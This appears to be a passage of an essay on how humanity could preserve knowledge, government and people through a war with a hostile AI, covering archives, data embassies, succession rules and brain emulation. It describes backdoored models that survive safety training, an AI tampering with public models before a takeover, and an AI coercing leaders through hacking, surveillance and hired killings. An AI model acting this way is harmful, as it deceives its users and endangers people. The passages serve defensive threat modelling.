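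Survivors without computers would have only the Tech Tree, a later addition that is mostly readable by eye. It describes software, computers and the technologies behind them. Jon Evans, who founded GitHub's archive programme, calls it "not so much a guide as a collection of resources" in Arctic World Archive's *The GitHub Tech Tree*, because almost all of it is existing material that wasn't made for readers in the distant future.

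GitHub mostly imagines milder futures, in which people still have working computers but have lost much of the software, and it thinks the archive is more likely to interest historians than to rescue anybody. The film would be more useful in a conflict where one side controlled the networks, because a hacker who can delete or rewrite online records cannot alter film stored in a mine. GitHub has also given film copies of thousands of its most-used projects to libraries in Oxford, Alexandria and Stanford, so an attack on Spitsbergen would not destroy everything.

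### Books that anyone can open

The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking, has taken a simpler approach. Its Manual for Civilization is a library in the foundation's bar, with room for about 3,500 books that can be read in daylight without special equipment. The foundation's *What books would you want to restart civilization from scratch?* gives an early count of 1,007 books on the shelves and about 1,400 approved.

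Only one of the library's four categories covers practical subjects, such as growing food, midwifery and forging tools. The others are great works of culture, science fiction, and books on history and the future. The Long Now Foundation chose this mixture partly to avoid "a bunch of books on how to make fire", according to its *Manual for Civilization Begins*. Survivors might prefer more practical books in their first winter. But the foundation presents restarting civilisation as a way to choose books and start conversations, and does not claim to predict a collapse. The library is also a single set of books in a city prone to earthquakes. The foundation planned to scan them for about $100,000, but the scans would be useless without a computer.

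Offline copies of Wikipedia are much easier to distribute. The English edition with pictures takes up a little over 100 gigabytes, so it fits on a memory card and can be read on a phone charged by a small solar panel. If a million people each had a copy and 99.9% of the copies were lost, 1,000 would remain. However, the phones would wear out within years, while a well-kept book can last for centuries. Wikipedia is also better at explaining what things are than how to make them, and its editors' rules exclude instruction manuals.

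### Why instructions are not enough

People can use some written knowledge almost immediately. Six level teaspoons of sugar and half a teaspoon of salt in a litre of clean water make a drink that can save a child with severe diarrhoea. Most crafts and industries require much more than a recipe, because they rely on tacit knowledge. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would keep a beginner upright.

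*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that even nuclear weapons depend on this kind of skill. If every designer retired without training a successor, a country that wanted the weapons back would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them, even with the textbooks. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two sociologists point to the Soviet Union, which had a spy's detailed description of the American bomb in 1945. Its scientists were excellent and Stalin gave them top priority, yet they took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken.

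This is not a clean test, because the Soviet Union was also recovering from a devastating war and had to produce the plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take shortcuts might manage a crude version fairly quickly. That is encouraging for survivors trying to rebuild pumps or lathes, since a crude version of most things would do.

The United States later had to relearn how to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that it had used in some of its warheads. It had stopped making Fogbank in 1989 and decided around 2000 to make more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government, reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. Workers did not succeed until 2008, and solving the production problems cost $69 million. Part of the trouble, according to Los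 Alamos National Laboratory, was that modern purification removed an essential impurity from one of the ingredients. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so even careful records would probably have left it out.

Science has similar problems in peacetime. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone. Every successful team had been in contact with people who already had a working one.

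### A toaster from scratch

In 2009 a London design student, Thomas Thwaites, tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials. He bought the cheapest one he could find, for £3.94, took it apart and set out to produce his own steel, copper, plastic, nickel and mica. Modern metallurgy textbooks were no help because they are written for readers with an industrial plant. He got further with a sixteenth-century book on mining, but his first iron was too brittle to use, and he eventually smelted some in a microwave oven. After nine months and £1,187.54, he plugged in the toaster. It heated up for about five seconds before the element melted.

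Thwaites's student art project is weak evidence about what a determined town could do. He worked mostly alone, but he had trains, telephones and experts to ask. Survivors could also use scrap, which he had denied himself, taking steel from cars and copper from wiring for many years before anyone needed to smelt ore.

His trouble with the textbooks supports a common objection to knowledge archives, that survivors would need simple methods first. A community with hand tools needs to know how to clean water, store grain, deliver babies and repair a plough, and cannot use a description of a chip factory or 21 terabytes of software. An archive for survivors should therefore include old manuals that engineers no longer use, and arrange them in the order people could follow them. The advanced material might still matter to the survivors' grandchildren, but only if somebody kept it safe until then.

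People also have to keep practising a skill to preserve it, so a small group can keep only a few. Suppose a refuge of 150 people has 90 adults of working age, each of whom can master one trade, and that every trade needs three people in case of accidents. The group can keep

90 ÷ 3 = 30

trades alive. The International Labour Organization's standard list of occupations has 436 groups. Covering all of them at three people each would take 1,308 working adults, and many of those groups contain several quite different jobs. Books would help the refuge relearn a lost trade later, but each apprentice would start without a teacher.

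### A stored AI model as the teacher

An AI model might fill some of that gap. Unlike a book, it can answer questions about the materials someone has on hand, or suggest from a photograph why a weld keeps cracking. Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025 that physics students at Harvard learned more from an AI tutor, in less time, than in a well-taught class.

Storing a model is easier than running it. At four bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes, so thirty of them would fit on one of Piql's reels. The table gives rough figures for running models of different sizes for eight hours a day on 200-watt solar panels, assuming each panel gets the equivalent of four hours of full sun a day. Survivors would also need batteries for cloudy days.

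| Model | Compressed size | Machine | Power | Panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 4 GB | Laptop | 50 watts | 1 |
| 30 billion weights | 15 GB | Desktop with a large graphics card | 500 watts | 5 |
| 1 trillion weights | 500 GB | Server with four data-centre processors | 5,000 watts | 50 |

A village could probably look after the laptop. The server would be far harder to repair, and one failed part might stop it for good. Laptops wear out too. If a village started with 100 and 10% of those still working failed each year, about 12 would be left after 20 years. Twenty years is enough time to train a generation of nurses and mechanics, but not to build a chip factory.

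A small model also makes mistakes, and beginners are the least able to notice them. A wrong dose could kill a patient before anyone caught the error. Survivors would need books to check the model's answers. And because a model is trained mostly on what people have written, filmed or photographed, the Fogbank workers could not have learned from one about an impurity that nobody knew was important.

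Nobody can write down how an AI model translates a sentence or finds a fault in a program, but copying the model's weights copies these skills exactly. If developers train robots to weld or operate machine tools, an AI will be able to store manual skills in the same way, which people cannot do with their own.

### Trusting the teacher

People who had just survived a war with AI might reasonably refuse to let one teach their children. The risk depends largely on what the AI can do. A small model on a laptop with no network connection can't attack anything and is far weaker than a system capable of defeating a government. It could influence people only through its answers, although that influence could be considerable in a village where nobody knew any medicine.

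An archived AI model's answers could be bad on purpose. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers can train a model to behave well until it encounters a particular cue, and that standard safety training may not remove the hidden behaviour. An AI planning a takeover could have tampered with popular public models beforehand. Survivors could detect tampering after a model's release if somebody had recorded on film the original file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. Almost any change to the file would produce a different code. A match would show that they had the model its developer released, but not that the developer's version was safe.

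An old model would be better than a recent one. A model from 2024 can explain how to make soap or set a broken arm, and it came out before AI systems could plan a war. Survivors could also check answers by asking models from different companies the same question, though similar training data may have given them the same errors. They should keep every model away from pumps, locks and weapons. If the enemy was still searching for survivors, even a solar panel to power a model might be too risky, and a book would be safer.

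They would also have to avoid relying on it for too long. If young people asked the laptop every time instead of learning the answers, the village would lose its medical knowledge when the last laptop failed. It would be safer to have the model train a few midwives and mechanics early on, who would then teach everyone else.

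## Governments built to survive the loss of their centre

Even with good textbooks, survivors could disagree about who owned which field, or who could agree to a truce on everyone's behalf. Governments usually settle such questions, but most keep their leaders and records in one capital, where a single attack could destroy both. A dispersed government keeps copies of its records elsewhere and decides in advance who takes over if its leaders die. It may also let regions act alone. These arrangements can preserve lawful authority, records of citizenship and property, and the ability to resist or negotiate.

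Keeping a government in existence does not protect its people. After the Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940, Estonian exiles kept alive the claim that their republic still legally existed. The United States never recognised the annexation, and in 1992 the last exiled leader, Heinrich Mark, handed his credentials to Estonia's newly elected president. But the exiles could do nothing to stop the Soviet authorities from deporting about 20,000 people from Estonia in March 1949.

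### Estonia's records in Luxembourg

In 2017 Siim Sikkut, Estonia's chief information officer, told the Bulgarian newspaper Dnevnik that his country was trying to build a digital version of its government in exile. The project, called a data embassy, is a server room that Estonia controls in Luxembourg, 1,600 kilometres away. e-Estonia (2020), the government's publicity service, lists the ten datasets that Estonia chose to copy there. They include the registers of people, land, businesses and identity documents, along with court files, pension records and the official text of the laws. With these, a government abroad could show who was a citizen, who owned a house and what the law was on the day of an invasion.

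Before the data embassy opened, Estonian officials took copies of state databases to their ordinary embassies every three months. Many of the records no longer existed on paper. State auditors found in 2018 that officials had copied only five of the ten critical databases and had never tested whether the copies worked, according to ERR News' *National audit office identifies weaknesses in critical database care*. The databases' owners thought they probably could not get the copies running quickly, because that would also require working software and support staff.

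ITPro's *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* reports that each ministry must now run a restoration test every year. The ministries must also prepare their backups so that other people could rebuild the services, since their own staff might be dead or under occupation. This second requirement covers some of the tacit knowledge that archives usually miss.

Nobody can alter or delete the copies in Luxembourg remotely. Allan Allmere, the official who led the project, says he could not erase them even with a gun to his head, according to Antena 3's *Politico: Țara care trăiește pe un hard-disk*. An enemy therefore has little reason to threaten an official into tampering with them.

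Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg is not legally an embassy, as Luxembourg's government explains in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017). The agreement protects the room and the data but gives no immunity to the people who look after them. Luxembourg's police and officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, except in an emergency such as a fire. Either country can end the agreement with two years' notice. Luxembourg may then hand the archives only to Estonia's authorised representative, and if it cannot identify one, it must protect the archives as it does its own. The agreement has no rule for choosing between a government in exile and one that an occupier has installed, so Luxembourg might have to decide.

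An analyst at the research firm Gartner described to ITPro an arrangement in which the host country keeps the servers and the home country keeps the only encryption keys, so the host cannot read the data. But a government that expects to lose its territory has to get the keys out too, and leave them with people the occupier cannot reach.

Estonia leased the room for five years at a cost of €2.2 million, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulling new data embassy outside of Europe*. With 1.3 million residents, that is

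€2,200,000 ÷ 5 ÷ 1,300,000 ≈ €0.34

per person per year, before the cost of equipment and staff. A place in a Swiss shelter costs about 23 francs a year, but it might save somebody's life.

At first the room held only backups. In 2026 Estonia added a government cloud there that can run services as well as store data. N1's *Estonija ima plan za slučaj ruske okupacije* reports that Estonia is now preparing to run all of the state's digital services from abroad if an enemy occupies the country.

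### Ukraine moves its data and South Korea loses some

Ukraine had to move government data abroad within a few months, a task Estonia had spent years preparing for. Ukrainian law required the data to stay inside the country, and according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022), parliament relaxed the rule only a week before Russia's full-scale invasion that February. One of the first cruise missile attacks hit a government data centre. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices to Poland, and later said it had helped Ukrainian ministries, universities and companies move about 10 petabytes of data. Vitalii Balashov, a deputy minister, called moving data out of the danger zone one of the best and cheapest ways to protect it, according to Antena 3. Ukraine is discussing a data embassy of its own with several countries.

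A hacker may still be able to reach a copy kept abroad. In December 2024 a cyberattack shut down many of Ukraine's state registers, including those for property and marriages. A pro-Russian group claimed it had also deleted copies in Poland. If so, it missed some, because the government restored the registers about a month later. Until then, people had trouble selling a flat or registering a birth.

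South Korea lost data in peacetime when a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025. The fire left 647 government systems offline, a count the interior ministry later raised to 709. A week after the fire, fewer than one in five of the systems was working again.

The fire also destroyed G-Drive, an online storage service on which more than 100,000 civil servants kept working documents. It held 858 terabytes, and there was no copy anywhere else. Officials explained that the system was too large and slow to back up like the others. But the disks for a single copy would have been easy to find:

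858 ÷ 20 ≈ 43

ordinary hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Ukraine moved more than eleven times as much in wartime. Even a copy that was several months old would have saved most of the files. Staff recovered some documents from their own computers and from a separate system for formally approved papers. A backup centre in another city, which the government had been planning for more than a decade, was not yet open.

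### Who takes over

A government cannot copy a president as it can a land register, but it can name successors. American law lists 18 offices in order, starting with the vice president and the speaker of the House of Representatives. When the president addresses Congress, nearly all of these people are in one building, so one of them, the "designated survivor", stays elsewhere.

Government departments need similar rules. The Federal Continuity Directive of January 2017 required American agencies to be ready to resume their essential work within 12 hours and sustain it for up to 30 days. They also had to name several successors for their most important posts. Parliaments are harder to replace because voters have to elect them. If more than 100 seats in the House of Representatives are vacant, the states normally have to hold special elections within 49 days.

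Succession rules deal with a leader's death. Some governments also authorise others in advance to act if the leader is alive but out of contact. Every British prime minister writes secret letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. This works only while the enemy cannot find the submarines, and Carl Shulman told Patel that an AI might find them by interpreting sensor data better than people can.

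Poland had to replace many leaders at once in April 2010, when an air crash killed its president, the governor of its central bank, the chief of the general staff and the heads of the armed services. The speaker of parliament took over the president's duties the same day, the other dead officials' deputies filled their posts, and voters elected a new president that summer. The prime minister and most of the cabinet were not on the plane, and the country was not under attack.

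An enemy can also use a list of successors as a list of targets. In Rwanda in April 1994, after unknown attackers shot down the president's plane, soldiers murdered the prime minister and the president of the constitutional court within a day. Extremists then formed their own government and led a genocide. Poland's procedure would have helped little there, because people inside the state were killing those with a lawful claim to lead it.

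### What studies of leadership killings find

The effect of an assassination is hard to measure because leaders are more likely to be attacked in countries already in trouble. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken dealt with this in *Hit or Miss?* (2009) by comparing assassinations with near misses, such as the 1939 bombing of a Munich beer hall that Hitler had left 13 minutes earlier. Luck largely determines whether an attacker succeeds, so differences in what happens next probably result from the leader's death.

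Jones and Olken found 251 serious attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. Autocracies were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after a successful attempt than after a failed one, but democracies showed no comparable change. The effects on war were less clear. Assassinations seemed to make small conflicts worse, and there was weak evidence that they shortened large ones.

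In *The Political Consequences of Assassination* (2008), Zaryab Iqbal and Christopher Zorn studied every assassination of a head of state between 1952 and 1997 and found that unrest and instability increased most in countries where succession was informal. This is the most direct evidence that succession rules help, although countries with good rules tend to be more stable in other ways too.

Studies of armed groups disagree more. Jenna Jordan (2009) examined 298 cases in which a group lost leaders and found that the loss did not make collapse more likely overall. Older, larger and religious groups were especially hard to destroy. Bryan Price (2012) followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and found that those that lost their leader ended sooner. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that did not, but the effect weakened as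 groups aged and disappeared after about 20 years. Patrick Johnston (2012) compared 118 successful and failed attempts to remove insurgent leaders and found that governments were roughly 30 percentage points more likely to win after a successful attempt.

Jordan and Price differ partly in which groups they count and how they define an ending. But both find that established organisations are better at surviving a leader's death, and nearly every state is older than the groups in their samples. A state with clear rules can therefore probably survive the killing of one leader. There is much less evidence about an enemy who kills the successors as well. If each of the 18 Americans in line for the presidency had an independent 90% chance of dying in an attack, the chance that at least one survived would be

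1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

Most of them work in Washington, however, so their chances are not independent.

An organisation can survive the loss of its leader and still make concessions. Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in September 2024. The group had a new leader within about a month, but by the end of November it had dropped its condition that the fighting in Gaza stop first and accepted a ceasefire.

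### Threatening one leader

An AI might prefer to frighten leaders into cooperating. Shulman suggests that an AI that had broken into enough computers would know where individual leaders were at any moment. It could use stolen money to hire people to kill one of them as a demonstration, then tell the others that they would die that day unless they cooperated.

Succession rules make a threat to kill a leader less useful to the AI, because a successor would replace them. But the leader has just as much reason to be afraid, and could sign an order before a deputy had time to take over. A country therefore also needs limits on what one person can concede under threat.

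In May 1940, Belgium improvised a limit on a captured leader's authority. King Leopold III surrendered his army to Germany and became a prisoner. His ministers, who had escaped to France, declared that he was in the invader's power and so unable to reign. They took over his constitutional powers and later continued the war from London. France's lawful government, by contrast, signed an armistice, so Charles de Gaulle, who had been a junior minister, had to build his authority in London almost from nothing.

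A joint decision also protects against threats, within limits. In a hypothetical group of nine officials, each has the same independent chance of giving in. The table compares what happens if one of them can surrender the country alone, if five have to agree, and if each controls a region and can surrender it separately.

| Chance that each gives in | One official decides | Five of nine must agree | At least one region surrenders |
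|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 61% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 96% |
| 60% | 60% | 73% | more than 99.9% |

Compared with relying on a single official, requiring a majority makes coercion much harder if most officials would resist, but easier if most would give in. Their chances of giving in also aren't really independent, since one public murder could frighten them all. Secret ballots and separate hiding places would help, but an AI that had hacked the officials' phones might know how they voted and where they slept.

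The last column shows the danger of splitting a country into parts that can each surrender. If one region surrendered, the other eight would still be free, which is better than losing everything, but the AI would have its first ally. Shulman thinks an AI could use better targeting and cyberattacks to strengthen its human allies so quickly that it would not need many.

### Local control and its costs

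Buterin wants physical security under local control so that an AI cannot capture everyone's defences at once. Some countries have a strong national police command, while others have local forces. If AI forces physical security to change quickly, he expects choices made in the next few years to decide which model prevails. He would combine locally developed technology with open-source technology, which anybody can inspect.

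Ukrainian towns showed both the strength and the weakness of local authority in 2022. In Melitopol, Russian soldiers abducted the mayor, Ivan Fedorov, after he refused to cooperate. They replaced him with a local councillor, but many residents protested, and Ukraine got Fedorov back in a prisoner exchange. In Kupiansk, a Russian commander threatened to storm the town, and the mayor handed it over three days after the invasion began. Ukraine charged him with treason. His surrender gave Russia a useful railway junction, but he had no power to surrender Kharkiv or Kyiv.

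Local authorities can also be slow to agree. If cases of a disease double every two days, ten days of argument between regions over closing the roads would leave

2⁵ = 32

times as many people infected. Missiles leave no time for a meeting at all. Local commanders need permission in advance to shoot them down, and the more people have that permission, the greater the risk that one of them makes a mistake.

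A region that never gives in can also make peace harder, because if every region may go on fighting alone, the national government cannot promise an enemy that the fighting will stop. This is Fearon's commitment problem. Civil wars provide some evidence for it. In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006), David Cunningham found that they last longer when more parties can block a settlement. Japan's surrender in 1945 was easier because one person could order it. Emperor Hirohito announced the decision on the radio and sent princes to the armies overseas to make sure they obeyed. If bombing had killed him and cut off his generals from one another, some of them would probably have fought on.

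Patel pointed out that scattered fighters with old weapons had outlasted the American army in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Shulman replied that the Americans could destroy any fixed position but held back for legal and ethical reasons, and could not monitor the whole population. An AI that had taken control of a country might watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in their phones. He therefore does not expect an insurgency to reverse an AI takeover, and thinks people would have to prevent it much earlier. His argument is weaker where the AI controls only part of the world, because resisters could get help from outside.

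Dispersed authorities may also share the same software. Suppose 20 cities run their own defences, and an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking any particular supplier's system. If all 20 buy from one supplier, there is a 10% chance that they all fall. If they divide equally among four suppliers with independent flaws, that chance drops to 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least five cities fall rises to 34%, and the expected loss is still two cities, but some cities will almost certainly survive to help the others.

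Estonia's plan to govern from abroad has shared dependencies, since it uses Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds as well as its own. Allmere told ITPro that he used to favour putting everything in the cloud, but changed his mind because three American companies have 71% of the European market. In autumn 2026 an accidental global failure of Microsoft's services took dozens of hours to repair and affected governments as well as companies, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Ten kraj w przypadku wojny przeniesie się do „chmury”*. Luxembourg is becoming a shared dependency too, since it hosts a data embassy for Monaco and, according to its deputy prime minister, others that it keeps confidential.

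Buterin mentions the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which a cyberattack disables almost an entire fleet and spares only the ships without networked computers. He thinks secure software will eventually offer a better defence than avoiding networks. Until it does, a government needs some way of working offline. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Functioning of critical services in the event of a data outage*, from January 2026, describes how well Estonia could manage. Operators would have to write down emergency calls on paper, and many people would have to go to a police or ambulance station because the phones would be down. Bank transfers would be much slower, and card payments might fail. Officials could not set off the sirens centrally, and the Rescue Board had not tested its other method. Public radio was the only national warning channel that would work without delays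 or problems, and people would need a working radio to hear it.

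## Freezing, scanning or copying people

Estonia can restore its population register from a backup in Luxembourg, but it has no way to restore the people listed in it. Human vulnerability may be irreducible, meaning that no technology could ever back up a person, or it may be only that nobody has yet worked out how to do so.

Several participants think people could be backed up in principle. Christiano thinks storing people and reviving them later would be workable, but unwelcome and almost certainly unnecessary. Buterin includes robot bodies with streaming backups on Mars in a list he calls "full science fiction", but he thinks they might be the only measure that would stop a biological war with an AI from being extremely dangerous. In his argument with Boaz Barak, Ryan Greenblatt listed emulated minds as a very costly defence against disease, alongside housing everyone in maximum-security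 biological laboratories. He also imagined a more extreme case in which weapons could hit any fixed place, so survivors would have to dodge with accelerations no human body could withstand.

### Embryos, eggs and sperm

Fertility clinics already store embryos in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, where chemical changes almost stop. In July 2025 a woman in Ohio gave birth to a boy from an embryo frozen in 1994. A store of embryos, eggs and sperm could therefore preserve family lines and genetic diversity through a long war. It would not preserve anyone alive now, so people with embryos in storage would have just as much reason to fear being killed.

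The embryos would also need people to bear and raise them. Suppose a refuge has 1,000 embryos and 50 women willing to carry them, that 40% of attempts lead to a birth, and that each woman has one child every two years. The refuge would get 400 children, but that would take

400 ÷ 25 = 16 years,

and the youngest would not be an adult for almost two decades after that. Artificial wombs are a long way from replacing these women. In 2017 researchers in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in fluid-filled bags for up to four weeks, but the lambs had already spent about 70% of a normal pregnancy inside a ewe. Nobody has grown any mammal from embryo to birth outside a mother's body.

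The tanks are fragile too. In 2018 a storage tank at a hospital near Cleveland warmed over a weekend, ruining more than 4,000 eggs and embryos. Reuters reported in 2024 that an Israeli shell had hit Gaza's largest fertility clinic the previous December and blown the lids off five tanks. The nitrogen evaporated, destroying about 4,000 embryos. A United Nations commission later concluded that the attack was deliberate, a finding Israel rejected.

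### Preserving a body or a brain

Cryonics organisations store dead people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. James Bedford, a retired psychology professor, was the first, in 1967, and several hundred people have followed. Prices range from about $28,000 to more than $200,000.

Ice damages cells, so technicians replace much of the body's water with chemicals that turn glassy in the cold. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota transplanted rat kidneys stored this way for up to 100 days, and the kidneys worked. In a 2025 preprint, Alexander German and colleagues reported that slices of mouse brain regained electrical activity after similar treatment. But nobody has revived a whole mammal from these temperatures.

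Another method preserves the brain without aiming to revive the tissue. Technicians pump glutaraldehyde, which locks proteins in place, through the brain's blood vessels and then cool the brain. The founders of the company Nectome preserved a pig's brain with this chemical and won $80,000 from the Brain Preservation Foundation, according to Mindful's *Would You Upload Your Brain to the Cloud?* The person could return only if somebody later scanned the brain and built a working model of it. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists how likely a well-preserved brain was to retain its long-term memories. The median answer, published in 2025, was about 40%. One of the researchers runs a cryonics company. Nobody has yet settled the question by reading a memory from a preserved brain.

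Neither method is much use against a surprise attack. Synapses, the connections between neurons, break down soon after death, so technicians have to be close by and ready. They would be unlikely to reach the victims of a bombing in time. To be safe from an attack, people would have to enter storage while still healthy, which would kill them with today's technology.

Storing everybody would also be expensive. At the lowest price, it would cost

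8 billion × $28,000 = $224 trillion,

roughly twice what the world produces in a year. People in storage could not work, negotiate or defend themselves, and somebody would have to keep topping up the nitrogen. In the 1970s a Californian cryonics group ran out of money, and nine of the bodies in its care thawed.

### How a brain might become a program

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from a simulation, which produces similar behaviour without copying its causes. Their example is a chatbot trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.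 Training a chatbot on a person's letters and messages would therefore not back that person up.

To emulate a brain, researchers would first have to scan it. One method is to preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that a human brain would need 30 to 40 million slices. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope.

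The next step is mapping, in which software follows each neuron from one image to the next to find which others it connects to, and people correct the mistakes. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that this can take 40 hours or more for a single mouse neuron, although a new program from Google could cut the work by a factor of about 80.

The last step is to write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, set their values and run them. A wiring map doesn't supply all of these values, because it shows that two neurons are connected but not exactly how strongly one affects the other. Researchers can learn more by recording a living brain, but no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The record for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is about half. Zanichelli and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to mapping a mammal's brain, but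 physics seems to prevent recording all of its neurons. They therefore expect that researchers will have to infer much of a large brain's activity from its structure.

### The distance to a human brain

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map showing synapses | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times over | 100% |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Whole brain | 100% |
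| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons | 0.2% |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, with 16,000 neurons | 0.00007% |

Most of these figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The human sample is less complete than the table suggests, because people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. A human brain is about 30 million times the size of a fruit fly's, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), so the amount of data grows enormously. Images of a fly's brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres take up around 80 terabytes. A human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. Taking 2.4 as a middle figure, that would fill

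2.4 × 10²¹ ÷ (20 × 10¹²) = 120 million

hard drives of 20 terabytes. The best compression reported so far, a factor of 128, would bring this down to just under a million. The finished model would be far smaller, at 3 to 5 petabytes by the forum post's estimate, or roughly 200 drives.

Schons puts the cost of the first human wiring map at about $100 billion. In the same essay, he suggests tens of billions for the first complete human emulation, by the late 2040s. The second figure is lower, even though the map is only one part of the project, because the first assumes today's equipment prices and the second is openly optimistic. He also warns that an emulation could cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a much lower figure for scanning alone, about $4 billion, but this assumes some 16,000 microscopes of a kind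 that nobody has yet combined with the necessary tissue treatment.

Even with enough money, researchers might scan the wrong things. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry, and nobody knows how much of the chemistry matters. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers could not scan it again if they later learned they had missed an important molecule.

Existing simulations are also much simpler than brains. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. They had to estimate the connections from an MRI scan, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has. Even so, the simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed.

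In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have emulated a fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, in a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A video showed the virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that the body came with its own programs for walking and grooming, which the brain model only switched on and off, so even random signals could have produced convincing behaviour. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, also objected that the model contained no individual fly's memories.

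The same problem would affect the first human emulations. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, which would give them a generic human mind. That might preserve something about how people think, but it would not back up any particular person. Many current models also leave out the slow changes in synapses that let a brain learn. A person emulated with such a model might respond sensibly for a few minutes but could not form new memories.

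An advanced AI could speed up the work, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that it would still take about a year, because chemical treatment takes weeks and researchers would want to test the process on mice first. People would also have to trust that AI with their brains, so the plan, like Buterin's other defences, depends on having a trustworthy AI before the untrustworthy one attacks.

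The available evidence shows that a person cannot be backed up like a file. The only methods detailed enough for a copy destroy the original, and scanners for living people are either far too coarse or can image only about a millimetre deep. However, this evidence doesn't show that human vulnerability is irreducible.

### Would the copy be the same person?

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) considers a case in which similar technology works. A machine on Earth records the state of every cell in Parfit's body and destroys the body, and another machine builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica remembers Parfit's life and carries on with his plans. In a second version, the machine leaves Parfit alive but damages his heart, so he has only a few days to live. He can talk by video to the replica who will take over his life.

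Most people find the second version more disturbing, because the man on Earth is clearly going to die. Parfit thought this worry was misplaced, because what matters in survival is that somebody in the future has the right psychological connections to you, such as your memories, intentions and character. He considered being replaced by a replica about as good as ordinary survival, even if the replica was not strictly the same person.

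Bernard Williams had argued against relying on memory to establish identity in *Personal Identity and Individuation* (1956–57). He imagined a man, Charles, who wakes up with the memories and character of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. If this made Charles Fawkes, the same change in his brother Robert would make Robert Fawkes too. They cannot both be Fawkes, since they would then be the same man as each other, and neither has a better claim. Williams thought it would therefore be empty to say that Charles was Fawkes even if only Charles had changed. He concluded that a person's identity also requires a continuous body.

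Parfit accepted that two replicas could not both be the same person as the original. But he thought having two successors could hardly be as bad as having none, so identity could not be what mattered. The two philosophers therefore disagree mainly about whether a person facing death should care that a copy will live on. No experiment could settle this, because the copy would sincerely say it had survived, whichever philosopher was right.

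For a hostage, what people believe matters more than which philosopher is right. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, about 27% thought that someone whose mind was uploaded would survive, and 54% thought that the person would die. In the earlier bargaining example, the deaths from a war cost the human side 20 out of a prize of 100. Suppose everyone had a backup, but only 27% of people regarded the copy as themselves, and only their deaths stopped counting. The cost would fall to

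20 × 0.73 ≈ 15.

The lowest share people would accept would then rise only from 20 to about 25. Backups would protect them much better if nearly everyone agreed with Parfit.

### Hostages who can be copied

Emulated people would need guarded hardware just as an AI does. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the requirement at 10,000 to 40,000 processors per person, mostly to hold the state of the synapses in fast memory. This is a rough estimate, which the writer worked out with help from an AI model. Taking 20,000 processors of 700 watts each, one person would use

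20,000 × 700 watts = 14 megawatts.

The small reactor that Jebari suggested for a refuge of 150 people could not power one emulated person. The 63-megawatt Yandex data centre that Ukrainian drones hit at Kaluga could run four. According to the forecast used in the post, the world will have the equivalent of about 100 million such processors at the end of 2027, enough to run 5,000 emulated people if the processors were used for nothing else.

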